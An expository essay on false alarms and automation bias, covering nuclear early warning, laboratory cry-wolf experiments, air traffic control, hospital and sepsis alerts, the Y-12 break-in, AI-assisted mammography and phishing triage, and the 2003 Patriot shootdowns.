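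George W. Bush, as a candidate, and Barack Obama, in office, both criticised the US quick-launch posture, but neither changed it. Recent official statements have focused on keeping humans in charge of any launch. Antony Blinken, as US secretary of state, said that artificial intelligence "should not be in the loop or making the decisions" about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

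These statements concern the last step, but the errors of 1979 and 1980 occurred earlier, in the systems that processed information for human decision-makers. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* illustrates this with the events of 3 June 1980, when officers gave weight to a display of random numbers even though their direct feeds showed no attack. If an AI system had produced a plausible assessment instead, a call to NORAD might not have helped, because the staff there might not have known how the system reached it.

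AI could also undermine confirmation by two sensors, even if a person still makes the final decision. If a single model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, one mistake in the model can make both appear to show an attack. The president would receive what looked like two independent reports, but the false-alarm rate could be far higher than the one in 10,000 that independent sensors would give.

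## What do frequent false alarms do to the people who receive them?

The duty officers in the American missile-warning system had to evaluate every possible threat, however many earlier ones had proved false. Most other people who receive alarms, such as nurses, security guards or families who hear a tornado siren, can choose whether to act at once, look for other evidence first, or carry on with what they were doing. Their experience of earlier alarms affects that choice.

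### Compliance and reliance

In an experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), people only partly adjusted to how valid a warning was. They kept responding to invalid warnings until the end of the experiment, and found them especially hard to ignore when the warnings were part of the display people were reading. Meyer then distinguished compliance with an alarm from reliance on its silence.

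False alarms should weaken compliance (responding when an alarm sounds) because they make each alarm less likely to be real. Misses should weaken reliance (assuming all is well when no alarm sounds) because they make silence less trustworthy. A perfectly rational operator would still trust the silence of a detector that never misses a threat, however many false alarms it gives. If real operators do the same, the one behavioural drawback of a low threshold is that people respond to alarms more slowly or less often (the cry-wolf effect). The benefit is that they can ignore the monitored process until an alarm sounds.

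### Predictive value and response time

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, tested the first half of the prediction in the laboratory. Participants did a tracking task while responding to warnings, with bonuses and penalties based on tracking accuracy and response speed. They responded fast when the warnings' predictive value was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At intermediate values, response times fell into a fast cluster and a slow one, so the average would have described hardly anyone's behaviour. According to Manzey and colleagues' summary of the experiment, fast responses predominated at predictive values of 39 per cent and above, and slow ones at 25 per cent, the lowest value tested.

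The participants' strategies were close to the best possible for the bonuses on offer. Leaving the tracking task for a warning that was probably false cost them money, so they delayed. The cry-wolf effect can be a sensible response to how operators are rewarded. It becomes dangerous when those rewards don't match the priorities the designers used to set the threshold. For example, a designer may think a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, while the operator mostly hears complaints about unfinished work.

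*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) is a meta-analysis of published experiments. Compliance rose with the share of alarms that were correct (slope 0.74), and reliance rose with the share of silences that were correct (slope 0.89). If these were all measured as proportions, a 10-percentage-point increase in correct alarms goes with an increase of about 7 points in compliance. People also checked other evidence more often when the system performed worse.

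### Do false alarms also weaken reliance?

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two kinds of dependence are separate. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while they watched a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, and this failure happened in half of the 30-second trials. One group had no aid. A second had an aid that announced every failure and gave no false alarms. The other two groups had aids that were each wrong in 32 of 80 trials. One aid made only false alarms and the other made only misses, and the students knew which kind to expect.

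| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Average response time, failures with an alarm | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Sensitivity of person and aid together (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The misses did not weaken compliance. When the miss-prone aid sounded, students responded as fast as those with the perfect aid. The false alarms weakened compliance a great deal, and the students who received them did worse on the gauge than students with no aid. They still agreed with 93 per cent of the true alarms, so their weaker compliance was mainly a delay while they checked the gauge before pressing the key. They also agreed with 35 per cent of the false alarms, which suggests that they could not always tell from such a difficult gauge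 whether an alarm was true.

Results from the joystick task contradict the simple theory. Dixon and colleagues measured tracking error in the seconds before any alarm or failure. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid had no reason to watch the gauge during that time, because their aid never missed a failure. Yet their average error was 243, compared with 182 for the miss-prone aid and between about 100 and 130 for the other two groups. They were apparently watching the gauge anyway, so false alarms had weakened their reliance on the aid as well as their compliance with its alarms.

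Those students may have had good reason to look at the gauge before the alarm. With 40 true alarms and 32 false ones, their aid sounded in 72 of 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so they could be nearly certain that an alarm was coming and that they would have to judge it. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but point out that the students' decisions were slower, when preparation should have made them faster. They also suggest that false alarms could damage trust in the whole system because they are audible and annoying, while a miss may pass unnoticed.

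*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 68 participants monitored drones with an imperfect collision-avoidance aid whose false alarms and misses were made equally noticeable. Both kinds of error then reduced trust by a similar amount. Participants showed more compliance with the miss-prone aid and more reliance on the false-alarm-prone one, as the original theory predicts.

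*The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025), a set of slides by one of the co-authors, appears to describe the same experiment. The imperfect aids were right 70 per cent of the time, and trust grew during the session only among people with a perfect aid. The loss of trust statistically explained the fall in compliance but not the fall in reliance. People may therefore stop relying on the system's silence for reasons that have little to do with trust, such as a habit of glancing at the data.

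The two experiments are compatible because they measured different things. Jackson and colleagues counted how often people agreed with the aid, while the joystick experiment measured where their attention went. Someone can agree with the aid every time it stays silent and still watch the gauge. The 2026 result makes it more plausible that the earlier spillover came from how intrusive false alarms are. False alarms are intrusive in most workplaces, so a manager who lowers a threshold should expect to lose some of the attention the alarm was supposed to free.

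*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, however, found that a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task, and concluded that the harmful systems were those prone to misses. But a 4-to-1 ratio can describe few false alarms or many, and the students with the joystick received 32 in 40 minutes.

### Matching, ignoring and checking

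People who know that an alarm is often false tend to respond in one of three ways. They may act on roughly the proportion of alarms they expect to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. They may ignore nearly all of them, or they may check the evidence before deciding. Manzey and colleagues studied all three responses in four experiments with 256 participants, who ran a simulated chemical plant. An alarm signalled when a container of the product seemed faulty, and participants could send the container for reworking or let it pass. The alarm's sensitivity was weak throughout, with a d′ of about 1.1. The researchers varied only the base rate of faulty containers, so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the alarms were real.

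In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was true. They knew from practice, and from the experimenters, what percentage of alarms were true. When it was 70 or 90 per cent, they acted on nearly every alarm. When it was 10 per cent, they acted on about 16 per cent by the second half of the session. On average, participants seemed to match their response rate to the percentage of true alarms, but individuals differed. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 acted on some and ignored others, and three acted on practically all of them. Even if an institution trains its staff identically, its response to an alarm may therefore depend on who is on duty.

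Matching feels like a reasonable compromise, but it wastes information. Suppose that a share $p$ of alarms is real, that nothing distinguishes the real ones, and that a person acts on a share $r$ of them at random. The expected cost per alarm is

$$r\,(1-p)\,C_{\text{FA}} + (1-r)\,p\,C_{\text{miss}}$$

This is a straight line in $r$, so the lowest cost is always at one end, where the person acts on every alarm or on none. If both errors are equally bad, the strategies give these shares of correct decisions:

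| Share of alarms that are real | Ignore all | Match | Act on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 10% |
| 30% | 70% | 58% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| 90% | 10% | 82% | 90% |

Ignoring every alarm is the best policy in the first two rows, but only because the experiment penalised both errors equally. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, people should act whenever the chance of a real threat is above 1 in 21, or 4.8 per cent, which means acting on all the alarms even in the top row. Matching can be reasonable when staff have time for only some of the alarms, or when they are actually selecting the ones most likely to be real. A nurse who goes to one alarm in five, for example, may choose it because she knows which patient is unstable.

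In the second experiment, participants could open a display that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on their other task, ordering chemicals. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90 per cent of alarms were false, no participant ignored nearly all of them, and most participants checked most alarms. Participants decided correctly 98 per cent of the time in that condition, but only 87 per cent of the time when 90 per cent of the alarms were real, because people who trusted the more reliable alarms often did not check them.

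Checking is worthwhile when it costs less than the expected loss from either alternative. If a conclusive check costs $k$, the condition is

$$k < p\,C_{\text{miss}} \quad\text{and}\quad k < (1-p)\,C_{\text{FA}}$$

The experiment's points system allows a rough estimate of when checking an alarm was worthwhile. A wrong decision about an alarm left participants four points worse off than a right one. In the first experiment, participants with mostly unreliable alarms completed an order worth 1.5 points about every ten seconds, so they gave up roughly 1.2 points during an eight-second check. On those figures, checking was worthwhile when between about 30 and 70 per cent of alarms were real. When 10 per cent were real, participants lost an average of 0.4 points by ignoring an alarm, a third of what they gave up by checking.

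Participants checked anyway, and completed fewer orders as a result. Those with the three less reliable alarms completed about 61 in each half of the session, compared with 75 when checking was impossible. They behaved as if a miss was about three times as bad as the payments made it. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant scenario may have made misses seem worse, or that people find it easier to forgive themselves for wrongly following an alarm than for wrongly ignoring one.

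The third experiment nearly doubled the length of a check, to about 14 seconds. By the same arithmetic, checking should then hardly ever have been worthwhile, but participants checked just slightly less, and only 3 of 60 ignored more than 80 per cent of their alarms. In the fourth experiment, a check again took eight seconds, but participants had a third task to do, which changed their behaviour more than the longer check had. When 10 per cent of alarms were real, participants now ignored most alarms, and 3 of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90 per cent. When 30 per cent were real, checking remained the most common response.

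A busy operator may therefore stop checking alerts even though checking has not become any harder. Testing an alarm before buying it may not reveal this, because staff who investigate every alert in a quiet trial may dismiss most of them during a busy shift.

### Air traffic control

A conflict alert warns air traffic controllers that two aircraft are about to come too close to each other. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) note in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* that the cry-wolf effect has played some part in aircraft collisions. To find out how common the effect is, they examined radar records of 497 alerts from five control facilities, including whether and how soon an aircraft changed course.

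Forty-seven per cent of these alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not fail to respond to true ones more often or respond more slowly, and aircraft did not come too close more often. According to Wickens and colleagues, the cry-wolf effect appeared to be absent, and controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

This is good evidence that skilled people can tolerate many false alarms, but it comes from a fairly favourable case. More than half of the alerts were true, and in the laboratory people still responded quickly even when the share was much lower. Controllers also watch the aircraft on their own screens, so they can see a conflict developing without the alert and quickly judge whether an alert makes sense. They may have acted promptly because of what they saw on the radar more than because of the alarm. The comparison also covered only five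 facilities, which may be too few to detect a modest effect.

A low response rate can also be misleading. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, which covers control towers and facilities that handle aircraft en route, found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were very brief. If an alert ends before anyone can act, or if the controller has already given the instruction that resolves the conflict, not responding does not mean that the controller has stopped paying attention to alerts.

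Some systems are far less reliable than the American one. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts that a system for West African upper airspace generated over 11 months. Experts classified 313 as false, which leaves a predictive value of about 0.6 per cent. The paper distinguishes false alarms with no justification from nuisance alarms, which are correct according to the system's settings but continue because the system does not account for what the controller has done to resolve the conflict. Controllers can understand a nuisance alarm, and it confirms that the system has detected the right aircraft, whereas an alarm with no visible cause gives them a reason to doubt the next one.

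### Hospital monitors and sepsis alerts

In January 2010, a heart patient died at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston after his heart rate had fallen for about 20 minutes. Dillon, Burns and John (2018) report in *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems from a Risk Analysis* that investigators found none of the ten nurses on duty could recall hearing the beeps at the central station or seeing the messages that scrolled across three corridor signs. Somebody had turned off a separate crisis alarm at the bedside the night before, but the investigators gave more weight to the nurses' desensitisation to the alarms that did sound. Hospitals call this desensitisation alarm fatigue.

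The nurses did not recall any alarm, whereas participants in the chemical plant experiment noticed an alarm and decided how to respond. If nurses no longer notice the sound, they cannot weigh the burden of checking against the chance of an emergency. A single death cannot establish how common this is, and investigators who know the outcome tend to think the warnings should have been obvious.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses during ordinary shifts at a children's hospital and measured how long they took to respond to monitor alarms. About 87 per cent of the alarms in intensive care, and 99 per cent on an ordinary ward, required no action. Nurses took longer to respond when they had received more alarms requiring no action in the previous two hours. The cry-wolf effect would produce this pattern, but a heavy workload could too, because a nurse with restless patients has more alarms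 and less time to respond.

Alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are harder to check than heart monitor alarms. A nurse can see whether a sensor has slipped off, but a doctor checking for sepsis may have to examine the patient, order blood tests and wait. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis prediction model that the medical records company Epic supplied to many US hospitals, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At the threshold they examined, the model flagged 18 per cent of all stays but only a third of those in which the patient developed sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one who had it.

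Those rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.5, which is too low for any threshold to work well. The 2021 figures describe the model's first version, and Epic has since introduced a second that hospitals can fit to their own patients. The figures come from comparing the model's scores with patients' diagnoses, so they show how many false alarms the first version produced but not whether doctors and nurses learned to ignore it.

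### Tornado warnings

Most households that receive a tornado warning have few ways to check it, especially at night, and taking shelter interrupts them only briefly. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from US tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries.

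This supports the assumption in Roulston and Smith's model that people take fewer precautions as false warnings become more common. The support is indirect because the study counted casualties and did not observe who took shelter. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways, such as how well forecasters can see approaching storms on radar, although the study used statistical controls to reduce this problem.

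### The alarm at Y-12

Early on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, where the United States stores highly enriched uranium. They cut through three fences and defaced the storage building before any guard saw them in person. According to Dillon and colleagues, the intruders set off an alarm, but security officers ignored it because Y-12 had hundreds of false alarms every month.

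The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes a longer series of failures. It found that guards knew immediately that several alarms had sounded but did not promptly send anyone to look. One officer silenced a local alarm without looking through the nearby viewing glass or gun port. Another checked with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose, and failed to notice the intruders it showed at the fences.

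A fixed camera covering the place where the intruders entered was also out of order, and had been for about six months. Guards heard the intruders hammering on the wall but took them for maintenance workers, who the guards said often arrived in the dark without notice. The officer who finally drove to the scene did not notice the intruders until they walked up to his vehicle to surrender.

Dillon and colleagues write that the alarms worked as designed and that the problem lay in how people resolved them. This is fair of the fence sensors, but some of the equipment that guards needed to resolve the alarms was broken. Managers had accepted this because they could send an officer to look in person whenever a device was out of service, a substitute that works only if the officer goes. A senior official told the Inspector General that heavy use of such substitutes, together with false alarms,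 may have made the guards complacent.

Many of the alarms came from a new security system, which had cost Y-12 more than $50 million but was connected to old sensors and wiring to save money. It was more sensitive than the system it replaced, and false or nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25 per cent, according to a later audit, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015). From May 2012 to July 2014, false and nuisance alarms made up more than 35 per cent of all alarms in an average month, even though the site took steps to reduce them after the break-in. Alarm station operators told the auditors that the repeated distractions made them less efficient.

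The 35 per cent figure makes the system look more reliable than it would have seemed to a guard. The audit does not give the causes of the other alarms, but intruders can have set off few of them, because nobody had broken into the facility like this before. To a guard deciding whether to get up and look, an alarm set off by a colleague opening a door is as much a false alarm as one set off by a faulty sensor.

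### What keeps people responding

The Y-12 case casts doubt on the most hopeful conclusion from the laboratory, that people will keep responding to unreliable alarms if they can check them easily. The students in the simulated plant checked their alarms even though it took eight seconds, but the officer at Y-12 silenced his without looking outside, which would have been quicker.

The most likely reason is the base rate. The least reliable alarm in the simulated plant was right 10 per cent of the time, so a participant who checked every alarm soon found a faulty container. Even if "hundreds" of false alarms a month meant only 300, Y-12's guards would have received 36,000 in ten years without finding an intruder. Under the cost rule, a check that takes a few seconds could still be worthwhile, given what the building contains. But until the night of the break-in, the guards would have gained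 nothing by checking and suffered no consequences for skipping a check.

Feedback probably matters for the same reason. In an experiment with 125 participants, Schuler found that people who learned after each trial whether the system had been right moved closer to the theoretically optimal behaviour. Feedback helps when real threats are frequent enough to learn from, but when threats almost never occur, people learn from it that checking is a waste of time.

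Air traffic controllers differ from Y-12's guards in almost every respect that the experiments identify. Over half of their alerts were true. They were already watching the aircraft when the alert sounded, so checking took no extra step, and they could usually see what had triggered it. They also dealt with real conflicts often enough to remember why the alert existed. Because controllers had all these advantages together, we can't tell from the field studies which matters most. The four plant experiments separate two of them. Being able to check made a large difference, but the length of the check made little, and a heavier workload brought back some of the cry-wolf effect.

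Controllers kept responding even when 47 per cent of alarms were false, and students did so even at 90 per cent when they had a reliable way to check the alarms and time to use it. Nurses on a ward where 99 per cent of alarms need no action have neither a quiet shift nor frequent emergencies to keep them attentive. For them, as for the guards, the expected harm from a missed emergency can justify checking every alarm, but it is unrealistic to expect them to keep doing so in response to the alarms alone.

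## When do operators trust a warning system too much?

The guards at Y-12 trusted their alarms too little, but people can also trust a warning system too much. Psychologists call this automation bias, which means relying on an automated cue, or the absence of one, instead of checking other evidence. An operator makes an error of omission by missing a real threat because no alarm sounded, and an error of commission by acting on a wrong alarm when other available evidence contradicts it.

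The word "bias" implies that the operator should have known better. That is often hard to establish, because anyone who follows a good but imperfect system will sometimes make a mistake when the system is wrong.

### The flight simulator experiments

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students stay on course in a simulated flight while watching gauges for readings that called for a response. Some students had only the gauges. Others also had a computer aid that alerted them to these readings and recommended what to do. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students knew from their training that the gauges were always right.

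When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who faced the same events without an aid. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation 65 per cent of the time.

The figure for commission errors has no control group, because students without the aid had no wrong advice to follow. But those students made so few mistakes with the gauges that misreading alone is unlikely to explain much of the 65 per cent.

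Professional pilots make the same errors. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested airline pilots in a simulator. Some of those who acted on a false engine-fire warning later remembered other signs of a fire that the simulator had never shown.

### Complacency and attention

Complacency and automation bias overlap, but the terms come from different research. Complacency is insufficient monitoring of an automated process. Researchers usually detect it when people are slow to notice that the automation has failed. If the system never fails, an operator can be complacent for years without making an error. Automation bias concerns the decision a person makes with an automated cue. An operator can look at all the evidence and still show this bias by deferring to the machine.

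Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain complacency and automation bias by how operators divide their attention. Operators become complacent mainly when they have several tasks to do at once. They shift attention from the automated process to the tasks they must do themselves, and they shift more of it when the automation performs more consistently. An omission error follows when the automation misses a problem in a process that the operator has stopped watching.

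Commission errors can arise in the same way, if the operator doesn't check the evidence that would contradict the alarm. But some people follow wrong advice even after opening every display they needed to refute it. Parasuraman and Manzey also attribute this to a lapse of attention, in which people look at the information without properly taking it in. They conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices and that simple practice or instructions don't remove either problem.

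### Mammograms that the AI got wrong

Radiologists increasingly screen for breast cancer with AI software that marks suspicious areas on X-rays. Imaging Technology News (2023) reported on an earlier study which found that incorrect AI advice could impair readers at every level of expertise. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied how readers' eyes move when the software is wrong. They tested 10 readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 cases without the software and, six weeks later, read them again with its marks on the screen.

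The researchers chose many cases that the software had got wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 and marked something harmless in another 14. It had correctly marked 26 cancers and passed 6 healthy cases.

| | Readers alone | Readers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, where the AI missed the cancer | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy cases cleared, where the AI raised a false alarm | 21% | 39% |

Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, described the first row as a 32 per cent higher sensitivity for unaided readers, but the difference is 32 percentage points. In relative terms, readers found about 80 per cent more of these cancers when they worked alone.

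In the second row, readers got better at clearing the software's false alarms, which is surprising because a simple tendency to obey the software would have made them worse. One possible reason is that the software shows a score with each mark. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case with three marks, two scoring 35 per cent and one 10 per cent. Six of the 10 readers wrongly marked something when they read the case without the AI, but only two did so with it. A low score may have reassured them about an area they would otherwise have found worrying.

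Readers may also have become less willing to recall women in general in the second round, which could explain both rows because they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy cases. All readers did the rounds in the same order, so practice or changed expectations could have contributed. The detection rate for the 26 cancers that the AI marked correctly would help separate the two explanations, because general reluctance would lower it but reliance on the software would not.

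The eye-tracking results modestly support the attention account. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it. This drop of about 6 per cent is much smaller than the drop in detection, so readers must also have judged what they saw differently, unless the few missing fixations were the crucial ones.

The test set makes the software look far worse than it would in a clinic. Of the 20 cases it did not flag, 14 contained a cancer. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has a cancer, so even a mediocre detector is nearly always right when it flags nothing. Readers who kept their usual expectations during the experiment would have trusted the absence of a flag too much, even if the same trust was appropriate at work.

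Software can make readers worse at finding the cancers it misses and still help them overall. Suppose that 80 of 10,000 women have cancer and the software misses 8 of them. If readers' detection rate on those 8 falls from 71 to 39 per cent, they miss between two and three more cancers. They can make up the loss by finding an extra 4 per cent of the other 72, but it is uncertain whether they do. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* summarises a study of 12 radiologists and 150 women in which overall accuracy was higher with AI, though there was no evidence of a difference in sensitivity or specificity. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* cites a study in which AI raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of specialists.

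Taib and colleagues recommend setting thresholds to reduce the software's misses, because readers may dismiss false alarms anyway. They also say this should not increase the number of marks, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. Reducing misses without adding marks would require a detector with a higher d′, meaning one that better separates signal from noise.

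### Security analysts and the reassuring verdict

*ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга* (Antipov, October 2026), an article on a Russian security website, reported that analysts who had received a "safe" verdict from an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without one. The figure probably comes from a randomised trial described in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono works for Microsoft, and the trial tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails employees have reported as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into revealing passwords or opening something harmful.

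In the trial, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 real emails. A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order without any AI. A second group of 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, and the emails it had flagged as malicious came first in the queue. A third group received the sorted queue but didn't know that an AI had sorted it.

The agent had made no mistakes on the emails that Bono sampled, so he created some. For a false reassurance, he took a malicious email, changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached a plausible explanation from a similar harmless email. Each queue contained one false reassurance and one false alarm. Analysts in the second group learned beforehand that about 80 per cent of the agent's "malicious" verdicts were correct, as were about 95 per cent of its "not malicious" verdicts.

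| Agent's verdict | Analysts' error | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly "not malicious" | Missed the attack | 46% | 17% |
| Wrongly "malicious" | Called a harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Correctly "not malicious" | Called a harmless email malicious | 14% | 35% |

The ratio in the first row is 2.7, close to Antipov's "three times". The difference in the second row is small and could be due to chance. A "not malicious" verdict made analysts considerably less careful, but a "malicious" verdict did not make them more likely to be fooled.

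Each analyst saw one false reassurance, so the main result comes from about 26 people who missed it with AI and 9 who missed it without. The order of the queue could also have contributed to this gap. In the AI group, the false reassurance always came after the first five emails, when analysts may have been more tired, while in the control group it could come anywhere. Comparing analysts who saw the verdicts with analysts who had the same sorted queue but no verdicts would remove the difference in order.

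Bono concludes that analysts should not read the emails that the agent clears, because they mostly agree with it. This saves a lot of work, but his figures don't support calling the lost protection minimal. Analysts still caught 54 per cent of the attacks that the agent had cleared. If the agent flags 80 per cent of attacks and analysts confirm 88 per cent of those, the company catches 70 per cent of all attacks. If analysts also read the cleared emails, the company would catch 81 per cent.

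Live operations show a similar asymmetry. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working security centre, where the assistant and analysts reached opposite verdicts on seven tickets. In all seven, the assistant had drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the ticket as benign. Only one was a clear error by the assistant, which had treated a malware sample in an alert's reference links as one found on the company's computer.

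The paper takes that catch as a sign that analysts remained vigilant. The catch is good evidence about errors of commission but weak evidence about errors of omission. If the assistant and the analyst had both closed a real attack as benign, the ticket would not be among the seven on which they disagreed.

Surveys have a similar limitation, because respondents can report only the errors they later discovered. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports that two-thirds of 536 IT and security professionals said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year.

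### Does it help to warn people?

Laws such as the EU's AI Act rely on human overseers to catch an AI system's errors, so it matters whether telling people about those errors makes them more careful. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which people without medical expertise classified images of tissue for an invented disease, using a simple rule based on the proportion of dark and light cells. For the first 60 images, an AI recommended answers and made systematic errors in one direction. Participants then classified 25 images without the AI.

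In the first experiment, telling people that the AI was wrong 20 per cent of the time made them less likely to follow its errors than telling them it was right 80 per cent of the time, although the information is the same. In the second, a general warning about AI errors and biases also helped. In the third, people who had both the AI and the warning still made more errors than people who had the warning but no AI, so the warning offered partial protection.

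Participants also tended to repeat the AI's systematic errors after they had stopped using it, though warnings reduced this effect. Repeating the errors is harder to excuse than following a usually reliable recommendation, because participants no longer had a recommendation to save them effort.

Vicente and Matute found no significant difference between an AI that gave false positives and one that gave false negatives, though their result doesn't rule out a small one. In Bono's phishing trial, by contrast, only false reassurance had a clear effect. The analysts in that trial had learned that reassuring verdicts were right more often than alarms (95 per cent of the time against 80), and they knew from their work that attacks are rare. Vicente and Matute's participants, who classified an invented disease, had no comparable reason to trust one kind of answer more. The asymmetry among analysts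 may therefore come from the reliability of the verdicts rather than from a general tendency to believe good news.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. On 23 March 2003 a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning to its base. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq after the system mistook it for a ballistic missile.

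According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered many such weapons worldwide, rather than only those Iraq was likely to have. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

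The Patriot crew had little other evidence to check, although their mistake looks like a textbook error of commission. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's electronic query, had probably failed. The battery also lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. Petrov, by contrast, could have operators look for missiles in the satellite's images. The Patriot crew could have asked how likely an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was, but they believed one was about to hit them, and their training discouraged such questions.

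In the second case, the crew made even less of a decision about the alarm. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew received an order to make their launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The "missile" on the display may have come from interference between Patriot radars.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the failures in its 2005 report on Patriot's performance. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, many within reach of several batteries. That created potentially millions of chances for a mistake, so even a very low false-alarm rate could produce a few disasters. Patriot batteries engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the war. The board found that the system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, and it recommended giving operators more control.

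John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system, reports in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a general blamed "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". The system's record around friendly aircraft did not warrant that trust. It is less clear that the crews were at fault, because the institution had chosen the classification rules and the training, and had left at least one battery without a way to check.

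### When obedience is the best policy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) analyses a case in which an operator should always obey an alarm, even one that he suspects is false. In an Israeli cheese factory, 30 containers each send an alert when they run out of milk. The operator then presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports a full container as empty. If the operator presses the button in response, he ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. Checking the container by hand takes 15 minutes and delays production, which costs 750 shekels if the alert was correct.

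The alerts are right 99.975 per cent of the time. Operators estimate that their memory of which containers are full is right 90 per cent of the time. If an alert sounds when the operator thinks the container is full, the container is still 99.775 per cent likely to be empty. Pressing the button therefore has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, while checking costs about 748.

Under the cost rule, a check is worthwhile when the probability that the container is full exceeds 750/(750 + 5,040), or 13 per cent. Because false alerts are so rare, the operator's suspicion would justify a check only if he were nearly 600 times as likely to become suspicious when the container is full as when it is empty. If his memory is right 90 per cent of the time, he is only 9 times as likely, and to reach 600 it would have to be right about 99.8 per cent of the time.

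Douer and colleagues express the human's contribution as a number. Let $Y$ be the system's output and $X$ the operator's action. The operator's share of causal responsibility is

$$\text{Resp}(X) = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)}$$

where $H(X)$ measures the uncertainty about what the operator will do, and $H(X \mid Y)$ measures the uncertainty left once the system's output is known. An operator who always obeys leaves none, so his share is zero. He may still have a duty to attend to the alarms, but he adds nothing to the decision.

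His colleagues judged him more harshly. In one scenario, the operator flushes a container that his supervisor had filled half an hour earlier. Four of the five employees who read it, including the supervisor and the finance chief, held him largely or fully responsible. Only the control-room operator defended what he did. Five people from one factory can't show how common this judgement is.

The colleagues also had a good point that the average figures don't reflect. A full container lasts about four hours, so an "empty" alert after half an hour is far stronger evidence of a fault than a vague memory of having filled something. They thought the operator should have called the supervisor. By the model's figures, calling about an alert he already doubted was worthwhile only if the call cost less than about 11 shekels. For an alert he had no reason to doubt, the limit was little more than 1 shekel.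 The factory gets about 144 alerts a day, so calling about every one would be a poor policy, even though a call about this one would have saved the milk.

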